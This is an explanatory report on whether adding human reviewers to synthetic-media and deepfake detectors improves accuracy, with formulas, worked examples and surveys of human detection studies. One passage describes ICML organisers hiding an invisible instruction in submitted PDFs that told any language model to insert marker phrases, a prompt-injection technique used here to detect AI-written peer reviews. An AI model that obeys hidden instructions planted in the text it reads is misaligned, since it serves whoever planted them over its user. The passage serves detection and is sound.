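# When adding a human reviewer makes detection of synthetic media worse

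## How people and detectors share the work of spotting synthetic media

Synthetic media are images, video, audio or text that AI has made or altered. A deepfake is synthetic media that reproduces a person's likeness or voice. Platforms, newsrooms, banks and universities look for synthetic media with detectors, programs that estimate whether an item is synthetic. They often add a reviewer, a person whose judgment contributes to the decision. They usually expect the reviewer to catch the detector's mistakes. Only some experiments support this expectation, and in some, the person and the detector together made more mistakes than the detector would have made alone.

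In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, a pooled analysis of 106 experiments, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) cite a test in which people had to tell honest hotel reviews from fake ones. The detector alone classified 73% of the reviews correctly, and people alone 55%. People who saw the detector's verdict before deciding got 69% right, which was 14 points better than people alone but 4 points worse than the detector alone.

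Vaccaro and colleagues use "augmentation" for cases where the person and the detector together are more accurate than the person alone, and "synergy" for cases where they are more accurate than the better of the two alone. If H, A and C are the accuracy of the human, the AI and the combination, augmentation is C > H and synergy is C > max(H, A). Negative synergy, C < min(H, A), means the combination is less accurate than either alone. The hotel reviews showed augmentation without synergy.

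These figures call for some care because of how Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) ran the original experiment, described in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*. No AI wrote the fake reviews. Ott, Choi and colleagues (2011), in *Finding Deceptive Opinion Spam by Any Stretch of the Imagination*, collected the first 400 by paying workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, one dollar each to praise a Chicago hotel they were pretending to have visited. Another 400, all negative, later came from the same marketplace, according to *Deception detection in text and its relation to the cultural dimension* (2021). Cabrera and colleagues also used a simulated detector, scripting its output so that every participant saw 22 correct verdicts in 30, and told participants that it was 90% accurate. Each version of the task had only about 25 participants.

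Seeing the verdict alone did not improve people's accuracy by a statistically significant amount. Only a group that also received notes on the detector's weak spots improved significantly, by somewhere between 6 and 22 percentage points over people working alone. According to the notes, the detector was right on about 40% of reviews shorter than 50 words and about 20% of reviews with more than three exclamation marks. The 69% figure therefore probably comes from this group, which was still less accurate than the detector. The notes did not significantly help on the ten reviews they described. The gain came mostly from the 20 reviews they did not cover, where the detector was right 19 times and people with notes followed it more often. Participants with notes had the information needed for synergy but did not manage to use it. Since the task had only two possible answers, a participant who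 accepted the verdict on those 20 reviews and reversed it on the other ten would have scored 26 out of 30, or 87%.

The same pattern appears with a working detector. Lai and Tan (2018), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, used the same collection of reviews and a detector that was 87% accurate. People scored 51.1% alone, 61.9% when they saw the detector's verdict, and 74.6% when they were also told its accuracy. The pattern does not hold for every task. When Cabrera and colleagues asked people to identify birds in photographs, using the same interface and a mock-up of the same accuracy, people scored 81% alone and 90% with help, an example of synergy, according to figures in Vaccaro and colleagues. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the software at a task are also better at knowing when to overrule it.

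### Ways to divide the decision

In the simplest arrangement, a person judges the media without a detector. Someone scrolling through a feed decides whether a clip of a politician is real, or a bank employee decides whether the voice on the phone belongs to the customer.

In advised review, a person sees the detector's verdict and then makes the final decision, as in the hotel review experiment. University teachers know this arrangement from Turnitin, whose software estimates how much of a student's essay AI wrote. Turnitin's *What should I do if the AI Writing score is high* leaves the decision about misconduct to the instructor. Advised review works only as well as the person can tell right verdicts from wrong ones. Over-reliance is following a wrong verdict, and under-reliance is rejecting a right one. Automation bias, the tendency to let an automated verdict replace one's own checking,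 causes over-reliance. This happened on a small scale with the bird photographs, where people who saw the verdict without notes did worse on two similar species of woodpecker than people who had no AI.

Under a confirm rule, an item is treated as synthetic only if the detector flags it and a reviewer agrees. ICML, a large machine learning conference, used this rule in 2026 to look for peer reviews that AI had helped to write. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. The organisers hid an instruction in the PDF of each submitted paper, invisible to a human reader, telling any language model to include two phrases drawn at random from a list of 170,000. A reviewer who gave the PDF to a chatbot and copied out the answer would probably submit a review containing both phrases. The organisers found 795 such reviews by people who had agreed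 not to use AI, had a human check every flag, and rejected 497 papers submitted by the offenders.

The human check at ICML could remove flags but not add them, so it could not catch reviews that lacked the phrases. The organisers concede that they may have caught only the most careless cases. They don't report how many flags the check removed, so its contribution is unknown. The same imbalance appears when both judges are people. In *The hybrid confirmation tree*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) note that requiring two people to say yes yields few positive decisions, while requiring only one yields many.

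Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) propose a tie-break rule in *Beyond AI advice*. One person and the detector judge the item separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person decides. At least one human therefore backs every outcome, and the second person need not see the detector's verdict. In 2014, essay scoring for the GRE, an American test for admission to graduate school, used a similar rule. Software checked the score that one human reader had given, and a discrepancy brought in a second reader, but the final mark came only from the human scores (Ramineni, Trapani and colleagues, 2014, *Evaluation of the e-rater Scoring Engine for the GRE*). Such rules require extra labour. In the ten data sets that Berger and colleagues examined, the tie-break rule would have called in a second person for 22% of cases with book reviews and 49% with the fake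 hotel reviews.

Sending only uncertain items to people can save labour. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (Muric and Minton, 2026) describes a policy with two cut-offs. For example, a payment company could clear every transaction with a fraud score below 0.2, block every one above 0.9, and pass the rest to an analyst. Moving the cut-offs further apart sends more transactions to analysts.

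### Hits, false alarms and calibration

Accuracy lumps together two kinds of mistake. The table separates them for an invented batch of 100 items.

| | Flagged as synthetic | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic items | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Authentic items | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| All items | 24 | 76 | 100 |

The base rate is the share of all items examined that are synthetic, here 20%. The hit rate is the share of synthetic items that the detector calls synthetic, here 16 of 20, or 80%. The false-alarm rate is the share of authentic items that it calls synthetic, here 8 of 80, or 10%. The detector's accuracy is 88%, but calling every item authentic would still give 80% accuracy, with a hit rate of zero.

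How much a flag should be trusted also depends on the base rate. In the table, 16 of 24 flags are right, or two in three. If only 2% of items were synthetic and the hit rate and false-alarm rate stayed the same, the detector would flag 16 synthetic items and 98 authentic ones out of 1,000, so about one flag in seven would be right.

Two ways of using human judges can be about equally accurate but make very different errors. Ott and colleagues had three students read 160 hotel reviews, half of them fake. The best student was right 62% of the time, with a hit rate of 36% and a false-alarm rate of 12.5%. Ott and colleagues then calculated the results of flagging a review if any of the three students judged it deceptive. Accuracy was almost the same, at 61%, but the hit rate rose to 61% and the false-alarm rate to 40%. A website that used this rule instead of its best judge would catch many more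 fakes but would also accuse about three times as many honest guests.

Calibration is how closely a person's or detector's confidence matches how often they are right. If a well-calibrated detector gives each item in a group a 95% chance of being synthetic, about 95% of those items are synthetic. A detector that assigned 90% confidence to each of the 24 flags in the table would be overconfident, because only 67% of them are right.

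Calibration matters most when a score decides who handles an item. Muric and Minton assume perfectly calibrated scores and a reviewer who never errs. Under those assumptions, reviewing the items with scores nearest 0.5 improves overall accuracy the most. But real reviewers make mistakes. If a detector correctly gives a group of items a 70% chance of being synthetic, calling them all synthetic is right 70% of the time, and a reviewer who judges 55% of them correctly will lower accuracy. A detector's uncertainty is therefore a poor reason to hand an item to a person, unless that person is known to do better on items of that kind.

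### From score to verdict

Lai and Tan used a detector simple enough to follow by hand. They took 1,280 reviews with known labels and used a standard algorithm to give each word a weight, so that the weighted word counts of honest reviews fell on one side of a line and those of fake reviews on the other. The weights can reflect, for example, that fake reviews tend to be vaguer about space and physical detail. The researchers then tested the detector on 320 reviews that were not in its training data. Detectors for images and sound mostly use patterns that a neural network finds in pixels or sound waves instead of word counts, but they also produce a number. Turnitin's software divides an essay into overlapping segments of a few hundred words and gives each sentence a score between 0 and 1, according to Idaho State University's *Using the Turnitin AI Writing Detection for Faculty*.

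Someone has to set the threshold at which a detector's score counts as a verdict. A lower threshold catches more synthetic media but also raises more false alarms. Turnitin's own tests found more false alarms among low scores, and University of Georgia's *Academic Honesty and Generative AI* explains that since July 2024 the software has shown an asterisk in place of any score from 1% to 19%. Higher scores are also imprecise. University of Kansas' *Why you should use caution with AI detectors* puts the margin of error at about 15 points either way, so a score of 50 could mean anything from 35 to 65.

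A detector learns whatever differences separated synthetic from authentic items in its training examples, and those differences may not hold elsewhere. New generators leave different traces, and compression can erase the ones the detector learned. The Kansas guidance warned that Turnitin had trained its tool on older language models than the ones students were using. The problem may be worse for video. *What I See is What I Hear* (2026), a study of how people with different hearing abilities detect deepfakes, points out that many detectors look for traces of tampering, such as a mismatch between an altered soundtrack and an untouched picture. A clip generated entirely by AI has no such traces. On the videos in *Deepfake Synthesis vs. Detection* (2026), human viewers did better than the automated detectors, the opposite of the result for hotel reviews.

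Unfamiliar material also undermines the plan of sending only uncertain items to people, because a detector can mistakenly give a new kind of fake a score of 0.02, and no reviewer would then see it. *Conditional Uncertainty-Aware Political Deepfake Detection with Stochastic Convolutional Neural Networks* (2026) notes that few studies have checked whether a deepfake detector's uncertainty marks its errors. *Disagreeing for All the Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites a comparison by Collins, Li and Nguyen across 22 datasets, in which choosing detectors video by video seemed to bring gains, but the gains disappeared when the test held back whole families of material from training.

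### Worse than what, by which measure, and for whom

Whether a reviewer makes detection worse depends first on what the reviewer and detector together are compared with. A university that forbids automatic penalties cannot let the detector decide, so it can only compare the pair with a teacher working alone, and augmentation is the right test. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that test where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation. A platform that could leave the decision to software has reason to require synergy. Without it, the platform pays reviewers and loses accuracy, though it may still want them for other reasons, such as having someone to hold accountable.

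Whether a reviewer improves detection can depend on the measure used. Suppose a reviewer checks the 24 flagged items in the table under a confirm rule. She clears all eight false alarms but also mistakenly clears four of the sixteen synthetic items. Accuracy rises from 88% to 92%, while the hit rate falls from 80% to 60%. If the items are student essays, eight honest students avoid an accusation, but four more machine-written essays pass. If they are recordings of customers authorising bank transfers, eight real customers avoid a delay, but four more cloned voices are accepted as real.

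## The arithmetic of adding a second judge

In advised review, four rates determine whether a reviewer improves on the detector. Let h be the reviewer's accuracy alone and m the detector's. When the two disagree, the reviewer switches to the detector's verdict at rate r if that verdict is correct and at rate w if it is wrong. A low r is under-reliance, and a high w is over-reliance.

### Advised review

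In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger and colleagues combine these rates under two assumptions. The person and the detector make their mistakes independently, so an item that fools one is no more likely than any other to fool the other. And people never abandon an answer that the detector shares. The final decision is then correct in three situations:

- Both are right, with probability hm.
- The person is right, the detector is wrong, and the person stands firm: h(1 − m)(1 − w).
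- The person is wrong, the detector is right, and the person switches: (1 − h)mr.

Adding these up and subtracting m gives the change against the detector alone:

h(1 − m)(1 − w) − (1 − h)m(1 − r)

The first term counts the detector's mistakes that the reviewer corrects. The second counts the correct verdicts that the reviewer overturns. Advised review beats the detector only when the first term is larger.

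Across ten data sets, Berger and colleagues put r at about 34% and w at about 20%. Suppose a person who is right 60% of the time reviews a detector that is right 90% of the time. Out of 100 items, the reviewer corrects about 5 of the detector's mistakes and overturns about 24 correct verdicts. Accuracy falls from 90% to about 71%.

Now suppose the reviewer is right 80% of the time and the detector 70%. In every 100 items, the reviewer corrects about 19 of the detector's mistakes and overturns about 9 of its correct verdicts, so accuracy rises from 70% to 80%. But the reviewer would have scored 80% without the detector, whose advice prevented about 5 errors and caused about 5 others.

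The general condition is easier to see in odds, where an accuracy of 80% is 4 to 1. With r at 34% and w at 20%, the pair beats the detector if the person's odds times (1 − w)/(1 − r), or 1.21, exceed the detector's odds. The pair beats the person if the detector's odds times r/w, or 1.7, exceed the person's. For a person who is right 80% of the time, synergy therefore requires a detector that is between about 70% and 83% accurate. Even with both at 80%, the gain is only about two percentage points.

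A reviewer who cannot tell good advice from bad switches equally often in both situations, so r = w. The pair's accuracy is then h + r(m − h), which always lies between the person's accuracy and the detector's, so such a reviewer can never produce synergy. Vaccaro and colleagues likewise argue that simple averaging cannot explain the results of their pooled experiments, because some pairs beat both judges.

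The two rates vary widely between tasks, which limits how far the averages apply. In the bird experiment, r = 34% and w = 20% would give the pair an accuracy of 81%. Their actual accuracy was 90%, which requires something like r = 80% and w = 10%, so those participants must have been much better than average at judging advice.

### A second person instead of advice

If both people have accuracy h and all three judges err independently, the accuracy of the tie-break rule is:

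hm + h²(1 − m) + h(1 − h)m

The three terms cover the items that the first person and the detector both get right, those on which the two people outvote a mistaken detector, and those on which the second person and the detector outvote a mistaken first person.

| Person alone | Detector alone | Advised review | Tie-break rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 90% | 71% | 79% |
| 80% | 70% | 80% | 86% |
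| 75% | 75% | 78% | 84% |

The tie-break rule still scores 11 points lower than the detector alone when the reviewers are weak and the detector is strong. When the judges are equally good, it scores 9 points higher than each judge alone.

Rearranging the formula shows that the gain over a single person is h(1 − h)(2m − 1), which is positive whenever the detector is right more than half the time. Improving on the detector is harder, because its odds of being right must be lower than the square of the person's odds. People who are right 60% of the time have odds of 1.5 to 1, and the square of 1.5 is 2.25, so they can improve only on a detector that is less than 69% accurate. For people who are right 80% of the time, the limit is 94%.

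The rule needs a second person only when the first person and the machine disagree, which happens with probability h(1 − m) + (1 − h)m. When the people and the machine are all 75% accurate, this happens on 37.5% of items, so the rule needs an average of about 1.4 people per item. *The hybrid confirmation tree*, by Berger and colleagues, compares this with a vote among three people in which the third votes only if the first two disagree. At 75% accuracy, the vote also reaches 84% but needs about 2.4 people per item.

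The formula for advised review also covers the tie-break rule. A second person who has not seen the detector's verdict sides with it at rate h when it is right and 1 − h when it is wrong. At 75% accuracy, r = 75% and w = 25%, much better than the 34% and 20% for people who saw the advice. This advantage requires the second person's judgment to be independent of the other two, and real judgments are less independent than the formula assumes.

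### The confirm rule when fakes are rare

This example applies the confirm rule when fakes are rare. Of 10,000 items, 100 are synthetic, a base rate of 1%. The detector has a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. The reviewer sees only the flagged items and agrees with 60% of the correct flags and 30% of the false ones.

| | Detector alone | Confirm rule |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic items caught, out of 100 | 90 | 54 |
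| Authentic items flagged, out of 9,900 | 495 | 149 |
| Share of flags that are right | 15% | 27% |
| Overall accuracy | 95% | 98% |

The reviewer has let 36 more fakes through, roughly one for every ten false alarms cleared, even though three of the four rows improve or appear to. The gain in overall accuracy means little because flagging nothing would give 99% accuracy.

The system's precision is the share of its flags that are right. The odds that a confirmed flag is right equal the odds that an item is synthetic, times the ratio of the detector's hit rate to its false-alarm rate, times the same ratio for the reviewer. Here that is 1/99 × 18 × 2, or about 0.36, which corresponds to a precision of 27%. A reviewer who confirms correct flags more often than false ones therefore raises precision, but the system catches fewer fakes if the reviewer rejects any correct flags.

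At lower base rates, a reviewer of this quality makes little difference. In *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes*, Ho, Khushu and Raza (2026) work through a defence against fraudulent calls that stops 90% of attacks and lets 99% of legitimate calls proceed. If 1% of calls are attacks, 47.6% of its interventions are justified. At 0.1% the figure is 8.3%, and at 0.01% it is 0.9%. A confirming reviewer who doubled the odds that an intervention was justified would raise this 0.9% to about 1.8%. Cutting the defence's own false alarms tenfold helps far more. If 0.1% of calls are attacks, letting 99.9% of legitimate calls through instead of 99% raises the share of justified interventions from 8.3% to 47.4%.

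Nobody knows the true base rate for most kinds of synthetic media, so Ho and colleagues recommend reporting precision over a plausible range. *The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset* (2020) suggested that fewer than one in a million videos might be deepfakes. At one in a million, only about one in 56,000 of the example detector's flags would be right, or one in 28,000 of those the reviewer confirmed. The estimate is old, however, and generators have spread since. As one remedy, Ho and colleagues propose checking only high-value decisions, such as large transfers, where attacks make up a larger share of the traffic.

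The base rate also affects how people judge. *You shall not pass* reports that people checking IDs made more mistakes on whichever kind was rarer. When 20% of the IDs were fake, they missed more fakes, and when 80% were fake, they wrongly rejected more genuine IDs. In the example above, the detector raises the share of fakes from 1% to 15% in the reviewer's queue, but fakes are still the rarer kind. A reviewer who confirmed 60% of correct flags in a test with equal numbers of real and fake items would probably confirm a smaller share in this queue.

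### Sensitivity and response bias

Signal detection theory separately measures how well a judge can tell synthetic items from authentic ones and how readily the judge calls anything synthetic. Accuracy combines the two. In this theory, every item is assumed to give the judge some impression of fakeness. The strength of that impression follows a bell curve for authentic items and a second bell curve, of the same width but centred higher, for synthetic items. The judge calls an item synthetic when the impression passes a cut-off.

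Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations. Response bias, written c, is the distance of the cut-off from the midpoint between them. Both follow from the hit rate H and the false-alarm rate F:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The judge leans toward calling things synthetic when c is negative and real when c is positive.

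A judge with a sensitivity of 1 and no bias has a hit rate of 69% and a false-alarm rate of 31%. Lowering the cut-off by half a standard deviation changes these to 84% and 50%, and raising it by the same amount changes them to 50% and 16%, though the judge's ability stays the same. In a test with equal numbers of real and fake items, accuracy stays between 67% and 69%. When 1% of items are fake, accuracy ranges from 50% with the lower cut-off to 84% with the higher one.

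Training can therefore seem to help when it has only made people more suspicious. In *Testing Human Ability To Detect Deepfake Images of Human Faces* (2022), participants who received advice did better on deepfakes and worse on real faces, apparently only because they labeled more images as deepfakes. If the test had contained only fakes, the advice would have appeared to improve detection.

The theory also predicts that, in this example, raising the detector's threshold would work better than adding a reviewer under the confirm rule. The detector has a sensitivity of 2.9 and the reviewer one of 0.8. If the detector's scores follow the two bell curves, a threshold high enough to reduce its catch to the same 54 fakes would flag only about 23 authentic items instead of 149, with a precision of 70% instead of 27%. Alternatively, at the confirm rule's false-alarm rate of 1.5%, the detector alone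 would catch 78 fakes instead of 54. Real scores rarely fit bell curves this neatly, and a detector that gives some authentic items very high scores would gain less from a stricter threshold. An organisation can test this on its own data before it hires anyone.

Berger and colleagues apply the same theory to taking advice. The reviewer has to tell correct verdicts from wrong ones, so r is the hit rate and w is the false-alarm rate. With r at 34% and w at 20%, sensitivity is about 0.4 and bias is about 0.6. People were poor at recognising bad advice and reluctant to take advice of any kind.

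When the detector is much better than the person, most of the lost accuracy comes from the person's reluctance to take its advice. In the earlier example, the person is right 60% of the time and the detector 90%. With a sensitivity of 0.4, that person can do no better in practice than accept every verdict and score 90%. Raising the sensitivity to 1 and choosing the best cut-off would bring accuracy to 90.2%, and a sensitivity of 2 would bring it to 92%. So few of the detector's verdicts are wrong that a reviewer needs to be very good at spotting its mistakes before overruling it is worthwhile. Berger and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about Lai and Tan's hotel reviews, finding that taking more of the advice would have let advised review match or beat the tie-break rule.

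### Shared mistakes

The formulas so far assume independent errors, but some items are hard for everyone. A heavily compressed video hides traces from both people and software. This makes their errors correlate, even if the judges never influence one another.

Suppose half of all items are easy and half are hard, and every judge, human or machine, is right on 95% of the easy ones and 55% of the hard ones. Each judge's overall accuracy is then 75%. Most of the items the detector gets wrong are hard, so a human reviewer could correct only 59% of its mistakes, rather than the 75% expected if human and machine errors were independent.

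The tie-break rule loses accuracy in the same way. Hard items make up half of all items but 84% of the disagreements between the first person and the detector. The second person sees only these disagreements, and so is right about 61% of the time instead of 75%. Overall accuracy drops from 84% to 78%, which removes most of the benefit over a single judge.

*Beyond AI advice*, by Berger and colleagues, analyses data that show an even stronger effect. When the detector was wrong and the first person right, the second person rejected the detector's answer only 47% of the time. When the detector was right and the first person wrong, the second person sided with the detector 71% of the time. Treated as rates of taking advice, these figures imply a sensitivity of about 0.5, hardly better than the 0.4 of people who saw the verdict. The calculation is rough because it uses averages over very different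 tasks, but it suggests that the tie-break rule did better mainly because it followed the detector more often, and detectors were right in most of the disagreements.

In *The hybrid confirmation tree*, Berger and colleagues build correlation into the formula. They treat the first person as a leader whose answer the detector and the second person each copy on some share of items, deciding independently on the rest. This copying is only a mathematical way to produce correlated answers. If all three are 75% accurate, the detector copies on 30% of items and the second person on 50%, the tie-break rule scores 78%, compared with 84% if all three decide independently. The researchers then measured the correlations in six data sets, one of them on deepfake videos. In all six, the tie-break rule beat a vote among three people but lost to the machine alone, as the model predicted.

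Correlated errors also make it less useful to send reviewers only the items a detector is uncertain about, because items near the detector's cut-off are often ambiguous for people too. In the example with easy and hard items, a reviewer who scores 75% on a random sample would score 55% on a queue of hard ones. An organisation that tests its reviewers on ordinary material will therefore overestimate what they add, and should test them on items from the queue they will handle. Reviewers would match their average on that queue only if the detector's difficulties were unrelated to theirs, for example because the detector had not been trained on a language or camera that the reviewer knew well.

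### When a hybrid can beat both judges

Advised review and the tie-break rule use only yes-or-no answers. A statistical model that also uses each judge's confidence can be more accurate with the same two judges. *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2022) gives the conditions under which a person and a machine combined this way outperform two people or two machines.

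They assume that each judge has a hidden score for every possible answer, that these scores follow bell curves, and that the scores of two judges correlate to a degree ρ. If s is the person's sensitivity and t the machine's, the square of their combined sensitivity is:

(s² + t² − 2ρst)/(1 − ρ²)

For two equally good people, the expression reduces to 2s²/(1 + ρ), where ρ is now the correlation between people. The same formula applies to two equally good machines, with ρ as the correlation between machines. The hybrid outperforms both pairs if its value is higher than theirs. This is more likely when correlations are high between people and between machines, but low between people and machines.

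Steyvers and colleagues had 145 participants sort distorted photographs into 16 categories, such as bear, boat and oven, and rate their confidence as low, medium or high. Five neural networks sorted the same 4,800 images. The estimated correlation was about 0.4 between a person and a network, about 0.7 between two people, and between 0.65 and 0.75 between two networks. People and networks tended to fail on different images, so combining their judgments could improve accuracy.

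Even so, the hybrid beat both a pair of people and a pair of networks only within what Steyvers and colleagues call a relatively narrow band, where the person and the network were similarly accurate. They computed the band using error correlations of 0.33 for the mixed pair, 0.62 for two people and 0.71 for two networks. With those values in the formula, the hybrid wins only if the network's sensitivity is between about 0.8 and 1.4 times the person's. If the errors of people and networks were uncorrelated, the range would widen to about 0.5 to 2.4 times.

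This is a stricter test than synergy because it compares the hybrid with two people or two machines. A hybrid can beat each of its own members and still lose to a pair of machines. In this model, an ideal combination never does worse than the better of its two members alone. If the detector is the better judge, adding the person raises the squared sensitivity by (s − ρt)²/(1 − ρ²), which cannot be negative.

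The gain can be tiny, however. In the confirm-rule example, the detector had a sensitivity of 2.93 and the reviewer had a sensitivity of 0.78. If their errors were independent, the best possible combination would reach 3.03. With a correlation of 0.33, it would stay at 2.93, so the reviewer would add practically nothing even if a computer weighed the two judgments perfectly. A reviewer who has the final say and weighs them by intuition is likely to do worse.

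Weighing the judgments well also requires data. Steyvers and colleagues' model used images with known answers to learn the correlation between judges and the reliability of each judge's confidence. On the most distorted images, mixed pairs were 74.8% accurate when the model used both judges' confidence and corrected for errors typical of each category, and 63.6% accurate when it did neither. The machine's confidence helped most, but the person's three-step rating also helped and takes almost no effort to collect. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* adapts the model to language models and also learns the correlation between human and machine from data.

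### Why good calibration is not enough

Such data are needed even if both judges are well calibrated. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) proves that no rule like following the more confident judge or averaging the two estimates is safe. Such a rule might be used when the detector reports a 70% chance that an item is synthetic and the reviewer thinks 40%.

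The theorem concerns two or more perfectly calibrated judges who each give a probability for a yes-or-no question. A collaboration strategy is any fixed rule that turns these probabilities into one answer. A strategy is reliable if it is at least as accurate as the worst judge in every possible situation, which is a very weak requirement. Under the theorem, every reliable strategy is non-collaborative, meaning that it always follows the same judge except when that judge is at exactly 50% or another judge is completely certain.

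A small example based on their proof shows what goes wrong. Twelve items fall into three groups:

| Items | Truth | Person's probability of synthetic | Detector's probability of synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Authentic | 40% | 70% |
| 2 | Synthetic | 40% | 100% |
| 7 | Synthetic | 100% | 70% |

Both judges are perfectly calibrated, and each assesses the same 12 items. The person gives five items a 40% chance of being synthetic, and two of them are. The detector gives ten items a 70% chance, and seven of them are synthetic. Alone, the person gets 10 of the 12 right and the detector gets 9. Following the more confident judge means siding with the detector on the three authentic items it gets wrong, so this rule also gets 9.

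If we add another twelve items with the roles of the person and the detector reversed, each judge alone is right on 19 of the 24 items, or 79%. Following the more confident judge gives the right answer on 18, or 75%, which is worse than either judge alone. Averaging the two probabilities produces the same mistakes.

The detector's 70% was accurate as an average over ten items, but none of the three items to which the person gave 40% was synthetic. Calibration does not measure how often one judge is right given the other's opinion, which is what matters when combining them. Anyone who had kept records of past disagreements in this example would have learned to call such items authentic, and would have got all 24 right. The same rule could fail badly on other material, so no fixed rule is safe everywhere.

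Peng and colleagues identify two ways around the problem. The first is to have independent judges, which is why majority votes work in theory, but nobody can guarantee that a person and a detector are independent. The second is to learn from data how the judges' answers relate to the truth, as Steyvers and colleagues did.

The exception for certainty suggests that the detector's verdict should stand unless a reviewer has proof that it is wrong. A confidence of 95% is not enough, because that figure may be badly off for the items on which the judges disagree. Proof usually comes from outside the media. Ho and colleagues describe an attempt to impersonate a Ferrari executive that failed when the recipient asked a question only the real executive could have answered. The response to such a question gives the reviewer evidence that the detector could not have found in the sound of the voice.

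The theorem is about guarantees, so it does not imply that combining judges usually fails. A rule that does worse than both judges in a contrived situation may do well on the items an organisation receives. The proof covers only fixed rules that give yes-or-no answers and are scored by the number of mistakes. If the rule instead reports a probability and is scored by squared error, averaging the judges' probabilities never does worse than the worst judge. Peng and colleagues leave open whether the result extends to questions with more than two answers, such as whether an item is authentic, edited or wholly generated.

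## How well people judge images, video and voices on their own

How much a reviewer can add depends first on how accurate they are on their own. Researchers usually measure this by mixing real and synthetic items and asking volunteers which are which. Diel and colleagues pooled 56 such papers, with 86,155 participants, in *As good as chance* (2024).

| Medium | Pooled accuracy | Confidence interval | Results pooled |
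|---|---|---|---|
| Audio | 62.1% | 38.2% to 83.2% | 8 |
| Video | 57.3% | 47.8% to 66.6% | 26 |
| Images | 53.2% | 42.1% to 64.6% | 18 |
| Text | 52.0% | 37.4% to 65.9% | 15 |
| All media | 55.5% | 48.9% to 62.1% | 67 |

Guessing would score 50%, and every interval includes 50%, so the data don't show that people beat chance. Diel and colleagues conclude that people perform at chance level, but that wording is a little strong, because the audio interval is so wide that listeners could be right less than half the time or five times in six.

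Diel and colleagues also estimate that people recognise a deepfake only 39% of the time. Overall accuracy can still be above 50% if people tend to call things real. If half the items were fake, an overall accuracy of 55.5% would mean that people correctly accept about 72% of the real ones. That figure is rough because the two estimates come from different sets of results, but many of the individual studies show the same imbalance.

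A later analysis, *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?* (Stockner, Convertino and colleagues, 2026), covers only still images of faces. It combined 51 experiments with 13,197 participants and found an accuracy of 56.1%, which is above chance. People did better on real faces than on fake ones. In experiments that tried to improve detection, accuracy reached 62.2%. Results varied widely between experiments.

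Somoray, Miller and Holmes (2025), in *Human Performance in Deepfake Detection*, reviewed 40 studies and judged them too different to average. The studies had between 19 and 11,088 participants, who saw anything from one deepfake to 100 pairs of clips. Some studies counted right answers, while others gave partial credit based on confidence. A pooled figure of 55% therefore poorly predicts how any particular reviewer will perform, because their material may be much easier or harder.

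### Still faces and moving ones

In *Is this real?*, Pehlivanoglu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested people and detectors on the same material. In their first study, 2,203 undergraduates each rated 200 faces on a scale from 1 (fake) to 10 (real). Half the faces were photographs, and half came from StyleGAN2, a generator from 2020. The students were right 49% of the time. They judged 67% of the real faces and 69% of the fake ones to be real. The better of two detectors, a neural network, correctly classified 97% of each kind. The other, based on unusual frequency patterns in an image, scored 79%.

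In the second study, 1,901 undergraduates watched 70 ten-second clips from the DeepFake Detection Challenge, a 2020 collection that consists largely of face swaps. They were right 63% of the time, accepting 75% of the real clips and catching 50% of the fakes. This time people did better than the two detectors, which were right 49% and 39% of the time. The more accurate detector flagged 83% of the fakes, but also 86% of the real clips.

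Pehlivanoglu and colleagues suggest that video gives people extra clues, such as a face's movement and its consistency over time, and that the detectors made less use of them. This may partly explain the results, but the choice of material and detectors also matters. The researchers discarded generated faces with visible flaws, which removed the clues that people depend on. For the images, they picked detectors known to find traces of the StyleGAN2 family of generators. For the videos, they avoided detectors trained on the same collection, and the two they used date from 2018 and 2019. They acknowledge that this may have lowered the detectors' performance. The study therefore shows that people can beat an old detector on video unfamiliar to it, but it doesn't establish that people are better at judging video in general.

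If these students had reviewed the 97% detector's verdicts on the faces and taken its advice at the average rates that Berger and colleagues found, accuracy would have fallen to about 66%. On the videos, the same rates would have given 63%, no better than the students did without the detector.

### Newer generators

Most research on fake faces still uses StyleGAN2 or similar generators. Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*, tested 524 people on faces from five generators and found that the newer ones were often easier to spot. Before any training, people judging one image at a time scored about 57% with StyleGAN2, 65% with StyleGAN3 (2021), 72% with GRAM-HD (2023), 89% with Stable Diffusion 3.5 (2024) and 78% with the image generator in GPT-5 (2025). Guo and colleagues attribute this to the kind of flaw each generator leaves. The two newest often produce faces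 that look too polished, which people notice at a glance. The older ones make small local errors, such as mismatched earrings or strange skin texture, which untrained people overlook.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) also report high human accuracy in *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*. They use data from *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026), in which 1,667 adults judged photographs and AI versions of them made in July 2025 with ChatGPT-4o and Imagen 3. The adults were right 85% of the time.

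But Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, found an accuracy of only 54% among 165 people who judged images from Midjourney, another recent generator. Pavão chose difficult cases, while Guo and colleagues used unretouched output from the generators. A forger can also generate fifty portraits and use the most convincing one, so Pavão's figure may be the better guide to how well a reviewer would do against a careful forger.

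Recent synthetic video is harder for people to detect than older synthetic video. In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) used seven recent generators to make silent five-second clips of a person speaking in public. People caught 52.6% of the synthetic clips and accepted 76.0% of the real ones. On two collections of earlier deepfakes they caught 74.5% and 69.8%, with similar results on real clips.

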